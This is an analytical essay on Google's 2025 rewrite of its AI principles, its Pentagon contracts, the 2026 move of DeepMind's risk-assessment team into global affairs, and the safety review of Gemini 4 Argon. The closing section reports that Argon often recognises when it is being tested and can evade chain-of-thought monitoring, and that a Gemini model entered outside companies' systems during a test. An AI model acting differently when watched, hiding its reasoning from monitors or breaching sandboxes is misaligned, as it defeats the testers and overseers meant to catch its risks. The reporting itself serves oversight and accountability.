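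The first two reasons justify a revision but don't explain why a company should stop promising not to build weapons. The third comes much closer to explaining it. Google did not mention in the post that it had removed the bans. It wrote that it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke" work or relied on widely available technology, which keeps part of the old four factors outside the principles. It added that its product policies still prohibited illegal uses.

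Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, writes in the essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis later told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". This is roughly true of the balancing test but plainly untrue of the principles on weapons and surveillance.

Before Google removed the bans, employees cited them when objecting to its military work. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter against the company's military contracts. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that they cited the clauses on overall harm, weapons and surveillance, and asked for a new governance body and a review of how military customers used the laboratory's technology. Google took no decisive action. Two years later, with the bans gone, DeepMind workers seeking union recognition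 asked Google to restore its written promise, create an independent ethics body and grant them the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*.

Human rights critics had already found the 2018 text too weak. They objected that Google promised "appropriate" human control without explaining who would decide what was appropriate, and they called for human rights impact assessments and independent oversight. The 2025 text doesn't explain who decides either, and this omission matters more now that reviewers have no bans to apply.

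### The review system in the 2025 and 2026 reports

Google published a progress report on responsible AI with the rewrite and another a year later. Both describe a system of launch reviews.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | Models must meet requirements on training data, performance, policy compliance and documentation. Apps must meet testing and design requirements that depend on the product and its users. | Staff test models and products against Google's policies and add safeguards. |
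| Launch decision | Executives with expertise in responsible AI decide after examining tests, safeguards and risks. | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models. Apps go through launch software, central expert risk reviews and product forums. |
| Release | Staff first, then trusted testers, a small share of users, and more countries and languages. | Gradual expansion across languages and regions. |
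| After release | Checks for new and remaining risks. | Automated and human monitoring for misuse. |

The 2025 report has more detailed requirements, while the 2026 report is clearer about which body approves a model. In 2026, Google also described an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. The council advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI but does not approve launches.

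In a 2026 report, Google wrote that its AI launches "undergo expert reviews". This presented review as a normal condition of release, and was much firmer than Google's earlier encouragement to apply for review. The only reviewer the report describes as having a veto is software in the Chrome browser that blocks an AI agent's actions if they don't match what the user wanted.

Google's accounts of its decisions had become less detailed. It had reported more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023 and listed the areas that received particular attention, including government work, surveillance and biometrics. The governance sections of the two later reports don't include a review count or such a list, and they describe no refusal like the one on credit scoring.

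The later reports count tests instead. Google's team of content testers, who try to provoke harmful output, had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025 and completed over 350 more in 2025. These figures are evidence that Google worked seriously to find problems, but they don't show what it did when it found them.

The best case study in the 2025 report is about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules. Google consulted more than 50 outside experts about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A council of senior internal experts then reviewed the assessment and "provided further feedback". Google did not say what the feedback was or whether it changed the release.

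Both reports mainly cover launches, but a military contract may not involve one. If Google sells an existing model to a new customer, the model has already passed its launch review, and the remaining question is whether that customer should have it. Google Cloud's deal committee used to decide such questions. In 2026, Richardson and King wrote that the principles guided "business decisions" as well as products, but neither report explains who reviews a contract.

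### Military contracts and the withdrawal from the drone contest

Before the rewrite, Google was already supplying cloud computing and AI to Israel under Project Nimbus, a disputed $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, wrote that Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers receive AI tools through the contract. Google has maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google has not published a review of the contract under either version of the principles.

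After the rewrite, Google expanded its work for the Pentagon. By May 2025 it was authorized to run some of its cloud services for secret American defense work. In January 2026, executives discussed the Pentagon work at a Google DeepMind staff meeting, which Business Insider reported from a recording. Hassabis said he was comfortable with the company's position and thought it made sense to help elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Thubron's *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*.

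Tom Lue, by then the laboratory's vice president of global affairs, said Google had a "robust process" for checking defense partnerships against the AI Principles, and that the main question was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". These quotations come from Claw Times, which summarized the original report, so the wording may not be exact. If they are accurate, the balancing test had become the test for military work too.

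A few weeks later, on February 11, 2026, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), citing records, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

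Google gave other reasons. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

The drone contest is the best evidence that reviewers could still stop a military project after Google removed the bans. It isn't conclusive, because Google could have withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the review. Bloomberg's report does not establish who conducted the review or what they recommended. Google may also have cited resources to be diplomatic, since it was still seeking Pentagon business and would not have wanted to call a Pentagon project unethical.

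Google withdrew only a few weeks after submitting its proposal, so the review probably finished after the company had entered the contest, which is odd in either case. Under the 2018 text, reviewers could have asked at the start whether the swarms were weapons.

### The classified Pentagon agreement

On April 27, 2026, Google signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks. The company called it an extension of a contract from the previous November. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, relaying a report by The Information that relied on an unnamed source, gave the main terms:

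- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google will help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Lawyers doubted that the second term restricted anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argued that words such as "should not be used for" express a wish without creating a duty. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to approve each target before anyone fires.

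On the day Google signed the Pentagon deal, more than 600 employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter arguing that the company should refuse all classified work. Harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", they wrote, as Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* (2026) reported. This is also a problem for any reviewer who has to weigh benefits against risks. The range of permitted uses is very wide, and on a classified network Google may never learn which ones the Pentagon chose. The reviewer would have to guess at *R* and could not correct the guess later.

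Google replied that it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security and remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. It did not announce the deal to its staff. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that the closest it came was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker supported the "lawful use of AI" but did not mention an agreement.

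Turner had tried to get Google to set stricter terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, suggested a review body under Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and sent the proposal to Hassabis. By his account, Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner, a safety researcher inside the laboratory, was campaigning against the deal, and his proposal suggests that he did not think the existing reviews were enough.

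Google gave its fullest statement about reviewing the contract in October 2026, after Turner and several others had resigned. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company followed "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which included compliance with its AI Principles and acceptable use policies. The statement implies that the Pentagon agreement was reviewed, but Google did not say who reviewed it, what risks they found, or whether anyone advised against signing.

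Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned that month, told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He also worried that Google could see little of how the Pentagon used its models. The press reports do not show that Google's models have selected targets.

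The 2018 text might not have prevented the agreement, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model such as Gemini. The old surveillance ban would have been more useful, because a reviewer in 2018 could have cited it to insist on a binding exclusion. Bullock noted that domestic mass surveillance can be lawful in some circumstances, so a contract for any lawful purpose could permit surveillance that breaks international norms.

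The distinction between custom and general-purpose work, which Google kept in its 2025 announcement, may explain why it left the drone contest but signed the classified agreement. Drone control would have required Google to build something for military use, while the agreement gave the Pentagon access to existing models. But Google also agreed to help change the filters, which weakens that distinction. A model with a looser filter would be a different product from the one that passed Google's launch review, and Google has not said whether its reviewers would assess the change.

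## The transfer of DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would hand over the running of Google DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. About three weeks later, the press reported that roughly 90 people who assessed the risks of DeepMind's models would move to global affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Google's first central review team had started in the same division in 2018.

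Google published the staff notes about the leadership change in full, but what is publicly known about the transfer comes mostly from a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. Other outlets repeated her report, so their agreement on the details adds little evidence.

### A new head for the laboratory

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, as Sundar Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and advise Google DeepMind's managers. Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and Google DeepMind no longer had its own chief executive.

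Cai reports in *Les coulisses des changements au sein de la direction de Google* that a Google spokesperson told Reuters Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu, who was responsible for getting Gemini models finished, was therefore also the person best placed to overrule the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC).

Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and two people told Reuters that it trailed competitors in internal tests of skills such as coding. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged the laboratory to work faster. Pichai wrote in his August note that Google had "to continue to move fast". Neither his note nor Hassabis's mentioned the RSC or the staff who tested models for risks.

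It is unclear whether the reviewers lost an ally in Hassabis. Reuters reported that he had resisted some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, but he had also defended the company's Pentagon work. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that, according to an engineer, Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, so the handover may have changed less than the new titles suggest.

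Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). By August, neither Dean nor Hassabis was in a position to take up Turner's proposal for a military review body under Dean.

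Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. But at a staff meeting on August 6, employees learned that some teams would move from DeepMind to other parts of Google, two people told Reuters. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the restructuring.

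### Ninety people and their work

Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the transfer, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that the move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganization.

The fullest English retelling is *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* by Blueprint for Free Speech, an organization that supports whistleblowers. It describes two main parts of the team's work. Some staff tested whether Google's models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

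The weapons tests can directly affect a launch because a worrying result triggers a response under Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Research on psychological effects probably has a slower influence. For example, if a study found that lonely users become dependent on a chatbot, the company might change how the chatbot talks about itself.

Helen King, who led the team, also co-chaired the RSC, so the transfer affected the council as well. The press reports do not establish how much of the council's work King's staff did, but her staff may have prepared many of the assessments that council members read.

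Google did not move everyone who worked on safety. Some of King's staff asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. In April 2024, Pichai had moved responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. It is unknown how many of the 90 had arrived in that move.

### What staff feared and what King promised

Members of the team worried that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and feared that they might not ask the right research questions as a result.

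King tried to reassure them. Her assurances reached the public indirectly, through Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news item based on coverage by Quartz, so her exact words may have been different. Each assurance left something open:

| King's assurance | What it left open |
|---|---|
| The direction of the team's work would not change | Who could change it later |
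| The team would keep its access to DeepMind | Whether this covered unfinished models and the developers' plans |
| It would keep its access to computing power | Who would decide if developers wanted the same chips |
| It would keep the same number of staff | For how long |
| Publishing research outside Google would remain important and have support | Who could stop a paper |

Staff could easily check the promises on computing power and headcount. Headcount may also help explain the refused transfers, since each transfer would have left King with a vacancy to fill.

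Access is much harder to guarantee. A team can have formal permission to use every model and still learn about a new project too late. When testers worked in the same organization as the developers, they could hear about a planned feature in a meeting or over lunch and start designing a test for it. After the move, somebody would have to remember to tell them. Google's reviewers had reportedly faced a worse version of this problem with Bard in 2023.

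Google's "sensitive topics" reviews of 2020, in which it reportedly pressed some researchers to soften their papers, also gave some reason to doubt the promise on publication. King could support publication in general and still lose an argument over a particular paper.

Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". If Kent Walker still oversaw both global affairs and Trust and Safety, as a former employee had told Fox Business, the transfer put the people who tested models and the people who reviewed products under the same executive. That could help them catch faults that arise between a model and an app, such as the one that affected Gemini's pictures of people.

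But in 2024 Google had thought it more important for researchers to be near the models, and it did not publicly explain why being near other responsibility teams now mattered more. The wider restructuring may also help explain the transfer. Brin had been pressing the laboratory's leading staff to devote themselves fully to Gemini, and a laboratory focused on that goal might prefer to have its risk assessors elsewhere. This would fit the timing, but there is no direct evidence for it.

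### Developers on one side, lobbyists on the other

Even before the transfer, people outside the Gemini team ran the assurance evaluations. But both groups worked for the same laboratory, whose head wanted to release competitive models. A tester who found a serious problem in the week before a launch would have to give their own senior managers unwelcome news.

Managers in global affairs are not responsible for shipping Gemini on time. This separation from product deadlines became more valuable in August, when Kavukcuoglu took over a laboratory that was behind its competitors and under orders to speed up. If King's staff no longer reported to Kavukcuoglu, he could still reject their advice, but he would have less influence over their budgets and careers.

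Global affairs staff have a different reason to dislike bad news. They have to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with powerful AI, often while those governments are considering new rules. A test showing that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon warns the developers, but a legislator could also use it to argue for a stricter law. This could affect the research even if nobody falsified the result. A manager might ask for gentler wording, hold a paper back until after a vote, or decide to fund another study instead.

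The weapons tests are better protected from this pressure than the research on chatbots, because outside organizations also test some of Google's models for severe risks and might contradict Google if it played down a result. A study of psychological effects is easier to drop, because if Google never commissioned it, people outside the company would have no results to ask for.

The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, in *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile*, saw practical sense in the move because so many discussions about model safety end up before regulators. It also noted that the team would be closer to the people who have to defend the models to the authorities. Both points are right. Policy staff who can consult the testers are less likely to tell a government something false. But they will also see, early on, findings they would rather not have to explain.

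A policy division can also be more cautious than a laboratory, because a scandal or a broken promise makes its work harder. Google's experience is mixed. The Responsible Innovation team belonged to global affairs when the company declined to sell general-purpose facial recognition. But in December 2022 Walker, the division's president, reportedly told executives to support faster AI launches.

Whether the transfer makes Google safer depends on how much access the team loses and how much more candid it can be. **The following figures are invented.** Suppose that testers inside the laboratory find 80 percent of serious risks, but pressure from developers keeps a quarter of those findings from the executives who decide on launches, so the executives hear about 60 percent of the risks. Testers outside the laboratory find only 65 percent, but 95 percent of their findings reach the executives,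 who therefore hear about 62 percent, a slight improvement. If worries about regulation hold back 15 percent of the outside testers' findings instead of 5, the executives hear about only 55 percent, and the team should have stayed where it was.

Google could have separated the testers from both interests by having them report to a committee of Alphabet's board, much as internal auditors do in many companies. The testers would still have needed guaranteed access to unfinished models, since a board committee is even further from the developers than global affairs is.

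### After early September

Google does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it completed the transfer on schedule. The transfer probably went ahead, since Google announced it to staff only days in advance and defended it to the press, but this evidence is from before the planned date.

The RSC's future is less certain. If King moved with her team and remained co-chair, the council that reviewed DeepMind's models would have one leader in the laboratory and one in global affairs. That could work well, since she would not depend on Kavukcuoglu for her position. Google may also have replaced her or given the council's work to another body. It has not clearly explained which happened.

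### The review of Gemini 4 Argon

The first major model after the planned transfer was Gemini 4 Argon, announced on September 30 for coding, office work and cyber defense (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). At first, Google gave outside access only to trusted cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program, because a model that can find and repair software weaknesses could also help an attacker.

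According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, these specialists and Google's own teams received a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Google therefore relied on choosing Argon's users carefully, whereas in AI Test Kitchen it had let outsiders try a restricted form of LaMDA.

Before a wider release, Google wanted to strengthen its safeguards in four areas:

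- misuse of the model;
- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads;
- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what its developers intended;
- the sandboxes, or closed environments, that are supposed to contain the model.

In September, Google had confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an outside test.

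Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. The company said it would improve the guardrails and make Argon more widely available "as soon as possible", according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. If King's staff had moved by then to global affairs, whose work includes dealing with governments, the division that spoke to officials about Argon also employed people who tested such models for the risks that concerned them.

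The restricted stage lasted 13 days. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon*, that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Two weeks is a short time to strengthen four kinds of safeguard, although Google may have been working on them for months. It is unclear who decided the safeguards were ready.

Google published far more about Argon at its general release than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published that day, described the company's approach. The model card has 14 pages, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217. The report includes a long assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with a part on independent outside testing. King's team did this kind of work, so her staff probably contributed,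 but they may have finished much of it before they were due to leave DeepMind.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the length of both documents but found many of the scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of changing which older model it used for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. There is no evidence that global affairs influenced how the results were presented, and a laboratory selling a model might be as tempted as a lobbying division to present them this way.

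By his account, the model card lists "ethics and safety reviews" among the evaluations and states that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds". Argon was evidently reviewed and had to meet certain standards, but it is less clear who reviewed it. The Launch Review forum, which approved Google DeepMind's models by February 2026, most likely approved this one. The RSC may have done the ethics and safety reviews, as it had for earlier Gemini models.

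Mowshowitz also noted that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the thresholds for severe risks. If one of these was a critical level for misuse, and if Google still followed its 2025 framework, a governance body had to accept a written safety case before October 13. Whichever body reviewed it would have been able to delay the release by rejecting the safety case.

He found that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognize when it was being tested, though he was unsure how far this affected the results. A model that behaves differently in a test can look safer than it is. Testers can look for signs of this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. But Argon could often evade this monitoring when it had a reason to, though doing so made it somewhat worse at hard tasks. Testers who can't rely on a model's answers or its written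 reasoning need to know how its developers trained it, and King's staff were afraid of losing that kind of access.
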